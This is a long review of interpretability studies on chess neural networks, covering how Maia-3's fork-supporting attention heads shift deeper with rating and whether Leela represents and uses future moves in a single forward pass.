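Litman measures how deep in the network a move's support lies. The "causal mass" of a head is the size of the change in the move's logit when the head is removed, ignoring its sign. The causal centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by mass:

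centre of mass = Σ (layer × mass) / Σ mass

Suppose only three heads matter for a fork, with masses of 0.6 in layer 2, 0.2 in layer 5 and 0.2 in layer 7. The centre of mass is (1.2 + 1.0 + 1.4) / 1.0 = 3.6. If a higher rating raises the two later masses to 0.8 and 0.6, the centre of mass becomes (1.2 + 4.0 + 4.2) / 2.0 = 4.7. That is more than a layer deeper, although the early head contributes as much as before.

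Mass spread evenly over layers 0 to 7 would give 3.5. The measure leaves out the feed-forward layers. It also counts everything later layers do with an early head's output as part of that head's effect, so it shows where removing a head makes a difference, not where the network finishes working out a move.

The 23-million-parameter network has 128 heads, 16 in each of its eight layers. Litman collected 500 royal forks each by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks from Lichess games, and tested every head on every fork at 19 ratings. This took nearly five million runs of the network. The main results cover only the forks that were the network's first choice at all 19 ratings. The last two columns of the table give the shifts for other moves, measured on all 500 positions in each set.

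| Forking piece | Forks counted | Shift from 700 to 2500, in layers | Part of the shift reached by 1200 | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 ± 0.04 | 74% | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 ± 0.04 | 52% | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 ± 0.03 | 63% | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 ± 0.04 | 62% | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. For each piece, the centre of mass moved deeper at all 18 steps between neighbouring ratings. Neighbouring ratings give the network almost the same input, so the 18 steps are not independent confirmations. Litman also shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, and the real shifts were larger than those produced by shuffling (p < 0.001).

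The network would play the same fork at every rating in these positions, but the heads behind that choice change. A circuit found at 2700, such as the one around L5H5, may therefore look different at 1100. The first 500 rating points account for half to three quarters of the shift, while the last 100 add only 0.002 layers for pawn forks and 0.013 for knight forks. The shift therefore mainly reflects the difference between imitating beginners and imitating ordinary club players, and has little to do with what distinguishes a master.

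### What deepens for every move

Part of the shift is not specific to forks. The network's best alternative to the fork also deepens, by a third to a half as much as the fork. Quiet moves, which attack nothing new, and blunders, defined here as moves that let the opponent take the moved piece for free, deepen too.

Litman uses these moves to argue that the centre of mass doesn't simply follow the probability the network gives a move. That probability generally rises with rating for strong moves, but the best alternatives deepen even though theirs falls from 0.13–0.15 at 700 to 0.06–0.09 at 2500. Blunders also deepen, while their probability falls by a third for bishops and by more than half for the other pieces.

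This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a move deepens because it becomes more likely. Another version remains possible because causal mass ignores sign, so a late head that makes a move less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. If late heads separate good moves from bad ones more sharply at high ratings, forks and blunders will both deepen, for opposite reasons. Reporting the sign of each head's effect would show whether this happens.

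Some of the mass may not affect the choice of move. If a late head adds 0.5 to the logit of every legal move, removing it lowers each logit by 0.5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Measuring only one move's logit doesn't separate this shift from real support for that move. Subtracting a head's average effect on all legal moves would remove the shared part, but might also remove some of the deepening common to every move.

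The second control replaces ablation with the logit lens. The point where a fork reaches 75% of its final logit also moved later as the rating rose, in almost every case, so ablation alone probably didn't create the effect. The two measures aren't fully independent, though. Suppose the early layers bring a fork's logit to 3 at both ratings, and the later layers add 1 at a low rating and 3 at a high one. The early layers then supply 75% of the final logit at the low rating and 50% at the high one, so the crossing point moves later for the same reason that the centre of mass does.

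Early results suggest that the shift also occurs in the 5- and 79-million-parameter versions.

### Which tactics deepen most

Litman expected the shift to depend on how many moves ahead a player must look, or on whether the move gives up material. To check, Litman ran a coarser version of the experiment on labelled Lichess puzzles, 350 per theme. The table gives the excess shift, which is the shift of the puzzle's solution minus that of the network's best other move in the same position.

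| Theme | Meaning | Excess shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal fork by a knight | The 500 forks from the main experiment | +0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate | A knight gives checkmate to a boxed-in king | +0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack | A piece moves and uncovers another's attack | +0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Hanging piece | An undefended piece is free to take | +0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
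| Fork | Any piece attacks any two targets | +0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Discovered check | A piece moves and uncovers a check | +0.178 | 0.133 to 0.226 |
| Mate in one | | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in three | | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Double check | Two pieces give check at once | +0.111 | 0.070 to 0.159 |
| Mate in two | | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Very long | A long solution without checkmate | +0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
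| Skewer | An attacked piece moves and exposes one behind it | +0.087 | 0.038 to 0.135 |
| Pin | | +0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

Long mates deepen no more than short ones, and sacrifices deepen no more than the best other move. Litman concludes that a move's content predicts its shift, but its difficulty doesn't. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, likewise found that language models used about the same share of their layers on easy and hard problems. However, the length of a solution is only a rough guide to difficulty. Lichess's puzzle ratings, which are based on how people fare against each puzzle, would be a more direct measure.

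The two themes with the largest excess may rank highest simply because they are the only ones that always involve a knight move. The best other move in the position will often be with a different piece, so if knight moves in general deepen more than other moves, both themes would rank high whatever their tactical content. Comparing knight solutions with other solutions within a single theme, such as discovered attacks, would separate this explanation from the tactical one.

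### One early head, two later ones

Removing the head L2H8 lowers a fork's logit by between 0.5 and 0.75, whether a pawn, bishop, knight or rook makes the fork. The effect stays roughly the same as the skill setting rises from 700 to 2500. At 700, L2H8 is one of the main contributors to a fork's logit. By 2500, other heads contribute much more, so L2H8 accounts for a smaller share of the total.

L5H2 and L7H12 behave differently. Their effect on knight forks grows four- to eightfold over the same range, and together they reach 30% of the causal mass at 2500. The other 126 heads share the remaining 70%, which is about half a percent each on average. (The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so L5H2 has no particular connection with L5H5 in the 5-million-parameter network.)

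Litman proposes that L2H8 computes something simple that every fork requires, such as where the forkable pieces are. At low ratings the network relies largely on this information. At higher ratings it still uses it, but adds later heads that make more precise computations for particular pieces. On this reading, a stronger setting builds on the shared early step instead of switching to a separate circuit.

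The ablations support the claims about how much each head contributes. L2H8 matters about equally for four kinds of fork. As the skill setting rises, its contribution stays level while those of the two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, grow. The account of what the heads compute is a guess based on pictures of their attention on one randomly generated position, at a setting of 2400. In these pictures, L2H8 links a square to valuable pieces that stand diagonally near each other. L5H2 follows the shape of a knight's move and is strongest between a valuable piece and a square from which a knight could fork it and another piece. L7H12 shows a blurred version of the same pattern, with some links that Litman can't explain.

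Attention pictures are weak evidence of what a head does, as the misleading bishop-shaped pattern in *Fork around and find out part 3* showed. L2H8's picture also fits its supposed role only loosely, because the two targets of a rook or knight fork don't have to be on the same diagonal.

It is also unclear how L5H2 could raise a fork's score. In the picture, it carries information from the forking square to the square of a valuable enemy piece, such as the queen. But a knight move's logit depends only on the squares the knight leaves and lands on, so information delivered to the enemy piece's square must pass through a head in layer 6 or 7 to affect the score. L7H12 could be that head, or L5H2 could act through weaker attention at the knight's two squares. Because L7H12 is in the last layer, it can affect the fork's score only through what it delivers to those two squares. Its attention from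 them in positions with real forks would be more informative than a general picture.

It is also unclear whether L2H8 has anything to do with forks, because Litman plots its contribution only for forking moves. If removing it lowered the logit of every legal move by about 0.6, the policy would hardly change, but the head would still look like a part that all forks share. The ablation sweeps on quiet moves and blunders should already contain the numbers needed to check this. Litman also gives the growth of L5H2 and L7H12 only for knight forks, so the claim that they specialize in knights rests on the pictures as well.

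Even if L2H8 matters especially for forks, it could carry different information for different moves. A patching experiment could test this. With Black's queen on c7 and king on e7, White can fork them on one board by advancing a pawn from d5 to d6, and on another by moving a knight to d5. If L2H8 carries the same information about the targets in both cases, copying its output from the pawn board into the knight board should work almost as well as leaving the original output in place. Copying in its output from a board without the queen should lower the knight fork's score.

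### Knowledge kept at low ratings

If an early head contributed equally at every skill setting, the network would still have some information about forks when it imitates a player who misses them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility directly in Maia-2, the previous network in the series. They used positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, and asked whether the low setting removes chess knowledge or leaves it unused.

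They trained linear probes for 172 concepts, including threats to individual pieces, at each of Maia-2's 11 skill settings. The probes were about 96% accurate throughout, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points across settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others.

Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move scores, training a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest setting. The low-rated activations must therefore contain enough information for a linear layer to pick much better moves.

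On positions about other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band but the lowest. A layer trained on positions with a threatened piece may therefore have learned little more than to rescue it. The evidence still favours a change in how the network uses what it represents, and it agrees with Litman's picture of a steady early contribution and growing later ones. Jiao and colleagues point out that their result does not show where the mechanism is. Maia-2 has only two transformer layers after its convolutional stage, so it could not show a shift like the one in Maia-3. Nobody has published probes for forks at different ratings in Maia-3.

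### Is a knight fork more than its parts?

Litman also measured the shift on edited boards like those from the earlier fork experiments, where the same move makes only one of its threats. In another version, the move attacks two pieces other than the king and queen.

| Piece | Fork | Check only | Attack on the queen only | Attack on two other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
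| Knight | +0.86 | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.56 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.27 |

The margins are about ±0.03 to ±0.04. For pawns, the fork shifts by 0.55 and the check alone by about as much. Litman interprets the differences between rows as a sign that the network organizes its knowledge more by piece than by type of move. In these figures, the knight differs most from the other pieces, while bishops and rooks are much alike.

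The knight fork's shift of 0.86 exceeds the 0.74 total for its two parts, which Litman calls consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. Such a feature would contrast with the 5-million-parameter network, where Litman found almost no interaction between the two threats until the final output (*Fork around and find out part 2*). But by the same reasoning, a rook fork would be less than the sum of its parts, since its shift is 0.52 and its parts total 0.63.

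Adding the two shifts also double-counts the deepening that every move undergoes. Correcting for this would lower the expected total and widen the knight's lead, so the double-counting does not explain the lead. The more serious problem is that a centre of mass is a weighted average of absolute values, and such averages aren't additive even when the underlying contributions are.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. An early head in layer 2 contributes +0.6 to a knight move at every rating. A late head in layer 6 contributes nothing at a low rating, so the centre of mass starts at layer 2. At a high rating, the late head contributes −0.4 to a knight move that threatens nothing, plus 0.5 for each threat the move makes.

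| Knight move | Late head's contribution | Centre of mass at the high rating | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | −0.4 | 3.60 | +1.60 |
| Check only | +0.1 | 2.57 | +0.57 |
| Attack on the queen only | +0.1 | 2.57 | +0.57 |
| Fork | +0.6 | 4.00 | +2.00 |

The late head only adds up threats, so it has no special response to forks. Yet the fork's shift is 2.00, compared with just 1.14 from its parts. This case is plausible, since L5H5 in the smaller network also lowers the scores of pointless knight moves and raises those of forks. The opposite error is also possible, because a dedicated fork feature in an early layer would move the fork's centre of mass towards the input and make its shift look small.

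So we can't tell from the shifts whether the larger network has a dedicated fork feature. A more direct test would apply the interaction formula from the earlier experiment to the larger network's logits at each rating. That requires the version of each board with neither threat, which the published comparison doesn't include.

### The opposite prediction, and human planning

Litman had expected forks to move the other way. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, the first post on the smaller network, predicted that tactics would become readable in earlier layers as the rating rose. The prediction drew on research by de Groot and by William Chase and Herbert Simon, which suggested that chess experts see a position differently rather than search more. The psychologist Tom Griffiths later gave Litman another reason for expecting this, which was that the earlier a network computes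 a feature, the more layers remain to use it.

Griffiths's argument may apply better to training than to changing the skill setting. Training can move a useful computation to an earlier layer, but changing the rating leaves each layer's weights fixed and can only strengthen or weaken what the layers already do. A network trained to imitate players of all skill levels might well compute what all players need in its early layers and refinements for strong players in its later ones. Monroe and colleagues found that making Maia-3 larger improved its predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones, which suggests that imitating strong play takes more computation.

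Litman compares the deeper shift with a finding about people. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search model to each player's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the model's search tree. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about one step. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same trend, but more weakly.

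Litman writes that deeper planning accounts for much of the players' improvement. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 Elo points gained to planning and 46 to attention (overlooking fewer features of the board). Better judgement of those features did not add to the gain (its estimated contribution was −6.6 points). Stronger players were also better at reconstructing the relevant features of a position from memory, which fits the older view that experts see the board differently.

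The comparison also depends on two meanings of "depth", the number of moves planned ahead and the number of layers of computation. A network can spend many layers on the current position without representing any future move. If the late heads that gain mass at high ratings were calculating further ahead, the shift toward later layers should be larger for mates in three than for mates in one, and larger for sacrifices than for captures of undefended pieces. In Litman's puzzles, the shift is statistically indistinguishable between the two kinds of mate, and it is larger for the captures than for the sacrifices.

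## Leela's look-ahead: future moves inside a single pass

Litman's layer counts in Maia-3 are at most indirect evidence of whether a network calculates ahead. Jenner and colleagues looked for the future moves themselves inside a single pass of the Leela network T82.

A network looks ahead if it *represents* future moves and *uses* them to choose its present one. A network that searches also *compares* lines by their outcomes. Jenner and colleagues argue that Leela does the first two, though the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. They did not test the third.

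### Hard puzzles and small changes to the board

The paper uses one puzzle as an example throughout. White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the Black king on h8. Black must capture the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

Because h4 is empty when the puzzle begins, it is a better square to check for signs of look-ahead than c8 in the earlier fork, where the queen already stands.

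Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. Many of these are easy to solve by recognizing a familiar pattern. To remove them, they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 the size of T82. They dropped a puzzle if this weak network gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find. They also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50%, so they knew which line to look for. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody could predict the third move if it depended on an uncertain reply. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

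The weak network also helped choose the second board for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a board only if T82's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected boards that made the position much better for the player, since these often just created a stronger move, such as capturing a queen. It then selected the remaining board that changed the weak network's policy least.

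In the example, the two boards differ on h6. A piece on h6 would stand between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, so Rh4 would no longer be mate. Black could still capture on g6, and White would have lost a knight for nothing. This change is useful because it spoils the first move only through its effect on the third.

### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the inputs differ only there. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect because the policy computes the knight move's logit partly from that square's vector. The architecture alone predicts both of these results, but it does not predict the result in the middle layers, where patching h4 has the largest effect.

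The pattern holds across the dataset. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, with a margin of 0.04. This is the fall from 50% to 13% worked out earlier. The researchers also found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55. The third move's target had more than three times that effect, even though choosing the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle favours the other squares.

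This shows that by layer 10 the vector for h4 contains information about the change on h6, and that the network's preference for Ng6 depends on that information. It doesn't show what the information is. It might represent a rook arriving on h4 and giving mate, or a fact about the present board, such as that only the h7 pawn stands between h4 and the king.

The dataset also mixes puzzles like this one with puzzles whose third move is a capture. In those, a piece already stands on the target square, so patching that square is ambiguous in the same way as patching c8 in the fork. Jenner and colleagues split their results by whether the opponent's reply lands on the first move's square, but not by whether the third move is a capture. A separate average for third moves to empty squares would be more convincing than the overall figure of 1.88.

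The opponent's move is much harder to detect. When it has a target square of its own, patching that square has little effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

The averages hide large differences between puzzles. In *38.3*, a short podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often reducing a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. The team examined some of these puzzles by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner conceded that this might not persuade anyone else.

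### Carrying information back to the first move

Information stored on h4 can't affect the logit of Ng6 until an attention head moves it to the knight's starting or destination square. Jenner and colleagues searched for such a head by patching each head's output in turn. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

The head's attention weights suggest that it passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights links those two squares in that direction. In the example, that would be the link from h4 to g6. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.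 The third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target takes over after layer 12, which is also consistent with this transfer.

This is the most precise causal result in the paper, because the intervention changes only one of the about 1.5 million attention weights that T82 computes for each position. But in most of the puzzles, removing the link lowers the log odds of the correct move by less than 1.5, so either other heads carry the same information or the choice depends less on it.

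If the network computes what a rook on h4 would do, it also needs to move information from h4 to the squares a rook could reach. T82 has attention heads suited to this. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention patterns of its 360 heads and identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads. Few heads seem to be specific to queens, and the researchers suspect that the rook and bishop heads together handle queen moves.

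To test the role of the heads for the third move's piece, the researchers blocked everything those heads carry away from that move's target square. If a rook moves to h4, for example, they blocked every attention weight in the rook heads with h4 as the sender. They left intact only the link back to the rook's current square, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the third. The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or using a random square, had little effect.

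The controls rule out a general importance of the target square as the explanation, because the effect depends on which piece will land there. They don't distinguish looking forward from passing results back. If the targets of the first and third moves lie on one line, a rook or bishop head could link them directly, and the intervention would cut that link too.

### Reading the third move

The remaining experiment asks whether the activations contain the third move in readable form. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on L12H12's attention score. It takes the vector of the first move's target t₁ and the vector of each candidate square y, and computes the probability that y is the target t₃ of the third move. Leaving out a constant:

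P(t₃ = y) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h is a square's vector, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce its 768 numbers to 32. Given g6, the probe should score h4 above the other 63 squares. It is called a bilinear probe because it multiplies two vectors. Another probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from, d4 in the example.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest, about 6,750. After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move's target square correctly 92% of the time. Probes trained on a copy of T82 with random weights were right 15% of the time, so training made the future square much easier to decode. A blind guess would be right 1.6% of the time.

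It is less certain how much of the third move the network itself has worked out. A trained network's vectors probably record which pieces can reach a square and how exposed the enemy king is. A bilinear probe can combine facts from two squares, so it might use these to make a good guess at the third move. Comparison with the random copy can't settle this, because that copy lacks these facts as well as the finished answer. A probe of the same form trained on maps of each side's attacks would be a harder baseline. The rise in accuracy through the layers is some evidence that the probe isn't just combining simple facts, because a network should be able to compute simple attacks early.

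In the interview with Filan, Jenner said the probe and the interventions have opposite weaknesses. The probe clearly concerns future moves but shows only a correlation, while the interventions show causation but require a separate argument that they concern future moves. An experiment combining the two would involve changing the third move that the probe decodes and checking whether the first move changes to match. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often makes the network play badly, but that other arbitrary changes to the activations do about as much damage. The team also has no example where adding a probe vector makes the network choose a different move.

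There is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and that it uses something stored on the squares of those moves. It is reasonable to infer that what it uses is the representation of the moves, since both kinds of evidence point to the same squares and to neighbouring layers. But the pin study in the searchless transformer is a reason for caution, because there too a probe could read a concept that the intervention could not isolate.

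### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same version of T82, but followed lines of five and seven moves. Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 filtered puzzles and added 2,200 seven-move puzzles, for which the filter had to be looser.

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land. The Ng6 puzzle is a 112, because Black captures on the knight's square and the rook goes somewhere else. The royal fork from the beginning, Ne7+, Kh8 and Nxc8, is a 123, because all three moves land on different squares. The label predicts how strongly the network depends on the last square in the sequence.

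| Pattern | Typical sequence | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | A sacrifice, its capture and a follow-up elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | A fork, a king move and a capture elsewhere | Moderate |
| 122 | A check, a blocking piece and the capture of that piece | Weak |

The same ranking holds for the fifth move, but only loosely for the seventh. In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's square matters most if the third, fourth and fifth moves follow the sacrifice pattern, and barely matters if they follow the 122 pattern.

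L12H12 behaves similarly. It is the most important head in puzzles labelled 112 and matters less in the others. When the sacrifice comes on the third move instead of the first, L12H12 mainly carries information from the fifth move's square. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism that works at any point in the line. This finding is the best evidence in either paper that Leela reuses one mechanism in many situations. But some patterns don't fit. In puzzles labelled 12334, for instance, the head carries information from the third move's square, although Cruz's rule predicts the fifth.

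Other heads matter more in other puzzles, such as L12H12 when the line ends in checkmate and L12H17 when it doesn't, mainly in longer puzzles. In 123 puzzles of three moves, no head has a strong effect. An ordinary royal fork would therefore belong to a group with moderate look-ahead evidence for squares and weak evidence for heads.

Cruz reports that the network can process information up to the seventh move of a line, which is the player's fourth. This was the furthest move Cruz could detect. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and in the set Cruz highlights, a probe finds that move only slightly more often than a probe on a random network does.

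Cruz also trained probes for the opponent's moves. They were highly accurate in puzzles labelled 12345, but patching those squares had little effect. The network therefore represents the replies, but there is no clear evidence that it uses them directly. The fourth move was harder to read than the fifth, which is strange because a network calculating one move at a time would need the opponent's fourth move before it could settle on the fifth. The network may represent the fifth move without first working out every step that leads to it, or it may store replies in a form the probe reads less well.

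### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz needed positions with two candidate first moves, A and B, each with its own clear continuation. Leela had to give both first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the player's pieces had to land on four different squares across the two lines. Cruz also left out mates. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. The published plots cover 267 of them in four sets, the smallest of which has 36.

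Patching the target of B's first move consistently made the network favour A. Patching the target of B's third move often had the same effect, and the same held when A and B were swapped. Cruz concludes that the model considers multiple move sequences.

This is good evidence for look-ahead along two lines, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. When two moves share nearly all the probability,

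log-odds of A ≈ logit of A − logit of B

If patching a square on B's line lowers B's logit by 0.5, A's log-odds rise by about 0.5 even if A's own logit stays the same, because probabilities must add up to one. Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information along each branch separately, with little attention between branches. Lin and colleagues describe largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves in BT4.

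This could still be called a rudimentary search if each move's logit measured how well its line ends, because choosing the largest logit would then mean choosing by outcome. To show that logits measure this, an experiment would have to make the end of one line better or worse by known amounts and check that the move's logit rises or falls accordingly. Cruz's patches show only that the network gives a move a lower logit when information about the follow-up is removed.

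Jenner told Filan about a more direct test, which the team tried on a few puzzles but never published. Each puzzle had two possible first moves that started a mating attack. The network's value stayed high when the researchers intervened on one of these moves, but collapsed when they intervened on both, by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Jenner takes this as a sign that the evaluation contains an "or" or a maximum, as if either mate were enough to keep the value high. The value is a single number for the whole position, so the rule about move probabilities can't produce this result.

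But the network might instead be adding a separate contribution from each mate. Suppose the position has win log-odds of −3 without either mate, and each mate adds 6. The log-odds are then 9 with both mates, 3 with one and −3 with neither, which correspond to win probabilities of 99.99%, 95% and 5%. On the probability scale, this looks like an "or". In log-odds, removing the second mate would lower the value by the same amount as removing the first. Jenner didn't say which scale the test used.

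Cruz ran a similar test on hand-built positions after finding no Lichess puzzle in which Leela's top two moves both sacrifice a piece and lead to mate. In one position, Leela chose neither mate, but L12H12 still attended weakly to the relevant squares. After Cruz changed the position to discourage the competing rook moves, Leela preferred the mating moves, and the attention became much stronger. Here the head also linked squares from different branches, unlike in the Lichess puzzles. Single positions like these can't show whether such links serve to compare the two attacks.

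In the post announcing the paper, Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction between look-ahead and search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but points out that it doesn't have to. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that is usually safe, which would be look-ahead but arguably not search.

### Patterns that span several moves

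A reader of the post thought that even "look-ahead" claimed too much, and suggested that Leela might have learned multi-move patterns instead. It would first learn that Ng6 is often good when the king is on h8, another White piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions. The move fails if a Black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a Black knight on g2 guards h4.

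Such a network would also need information about h4, and removing it would also make Ng6 less likely. The reader therefore argued that patching and ablation can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle. These methods show that the network contains and uses certain information, but any network that solves the puzzle would need that information. Look-ahead differs in how the network gets the information, and in whether the same procedure would work on a combination the network had never seen.

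Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuous scale. A network could learn the Ng6 rule for exactly those squares, or also for their mirror image on the other side of the board. It could also learn the more general rule that a pawn shielding its king from a rook isn't free to capture. As the rules get broader, Jenner sees no point where pattern recognition stops and look-ahead begins. Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle, and cites the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in many kinds of position.

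The reader proposed an experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to forced mate, leaving one tactical theme out of the mate examples but keeping it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it has learned and recognize the mate at the end, while one that relies on patterns could not. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow theme, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Jenner also thought success was more likely the more computation the two outputs share, so success might reflect shared features as much as look-ahead.

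In September 2024 the critic published a test that needed no new training. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating attack because it has found the mate, its value should show that it is winning, but the value may remain modest if Leela has only recognized a promising move. The critic used composed chess problems, which are unlike positions from ordinary games and are designed to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German composition society, 54,424 passed checks by Stockfish, and 1,895 of these, mostly forced mates, had a single winning move.

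Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the mates, but it predicted low chances of winning. The average was about 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to zero, even though White was winning and Leela had picked the right move. Leela also did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect from calculation. The critic accepted that a general look-ahead mechanism might contribute occasionally, but ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's strength.

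Jenner disputed how much the test could show. The problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, because it looks natural. The weak-network filter is meant to remove such cases. If Leela is finding these moves by luck, the weak network should also give them a fair probability, Leela should often go wrong later in the line, and patching should have smaller effects than in the original puzzles. Jenner nevertheless agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and guessed that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns.

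The low values are evidence against a general procedure that works on any position. They don't contradict the patching results, which come from another kind of position. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions on the filtered puzzles, this time measuring the win log-odds, and found similar effects. Removing L12H12 lowered the win log-odds by 0.49, about as much as it lowered the log-odds of the correct move, so the value in those puzzles depends on information that L12H12 carries. Measuring Leela's values on the filtered puzzles, and patching the composed ones, would show whether the two sets of results conflict or differ only because the positions do.

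The result for longer mates is harder to interpret. The critic suspects that shorter problems begin with more surprising moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make ingenious. If so, the length of the mate is a poor guide to how much calculation the first move requires.

Cruz, who extended the look-ahead results further than anyone, also accepts that the results can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The dispute is partly about words, because a multi-move pattern that applies to many pieces and squares does much of what look-ahead does. The factual disagreement is over how far the mechanism generalizes. L12H12's behaviour at different points in a line suggests that the mechanism generalizes to some extent, but the composed problems suggest that this is limited.

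### What the choice of puzzles does to the result

The researchers measured these effects in positions they chose because look-ahead seemed likely there, and they have never said that Leela looks ahead everywhere. Before they used the weak network to filter the puzzles, their results were noisy and the effects often small. They set the thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them to the interpretability results, but they decided to filter only after those noisier experiments. The figure of 1.88 therefore applies to puzzles where the simplest kind of pattern recognition fails, and we can infer little from it about an average position.

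One reader hoped that similar methods might one day reveal an AI system's plans. Jenner considers the work only mildly useful for AI safety. He replied that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in normal positions.

The filter also changes which tactics the data contain. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, mainly because sacrifices are hard for the weak network. The effects are much stronger when the two moves land on the same square. When they don't, L12H12's weight linking the third move's target square to the first move's matters less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined, so the head may have a different function in those puzzles.

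This is a serious gap for forks. The weak network would probably find a simple royal fork like Ne7+, so the filter would remove it. The remaining forks are the hard ones, and unless the forking piece is a sacrifice, they belong to the 17% of puzzles where the effects are weaker. Jenner and colleagues introduce their question with a network that chooses forks because of their geometry, but their evidence does not show whether Leela plays ordinary forks that way.

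Requiring Leela to solve the puzzle gives the researchers a known line to look for, but it also makes the probe's task easier. Leela must give the correct third move at least 50% probability once that position is on the board, so the dataset includes only follow-ups that the network can already find without looking ahead to them. The 92% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often Leela represents the third move in advance across all positions. The experiments also can't detect cases where Leela plays a wrong move because it followed a wrong line.

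Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because it is hard for a network to switch off a mechanism completely, but that simpler rules often determine the move first. Probing and patching the easy puzzles that the filter removed would test this. If Jenner is right, a probe should still find the third move in those puzzles, but patching that move's square should change little. The original tests were also biased towards positions that Leela solves, but Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller causal effects.

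## Leela's forgotten puzzles: solutions found and then overridden

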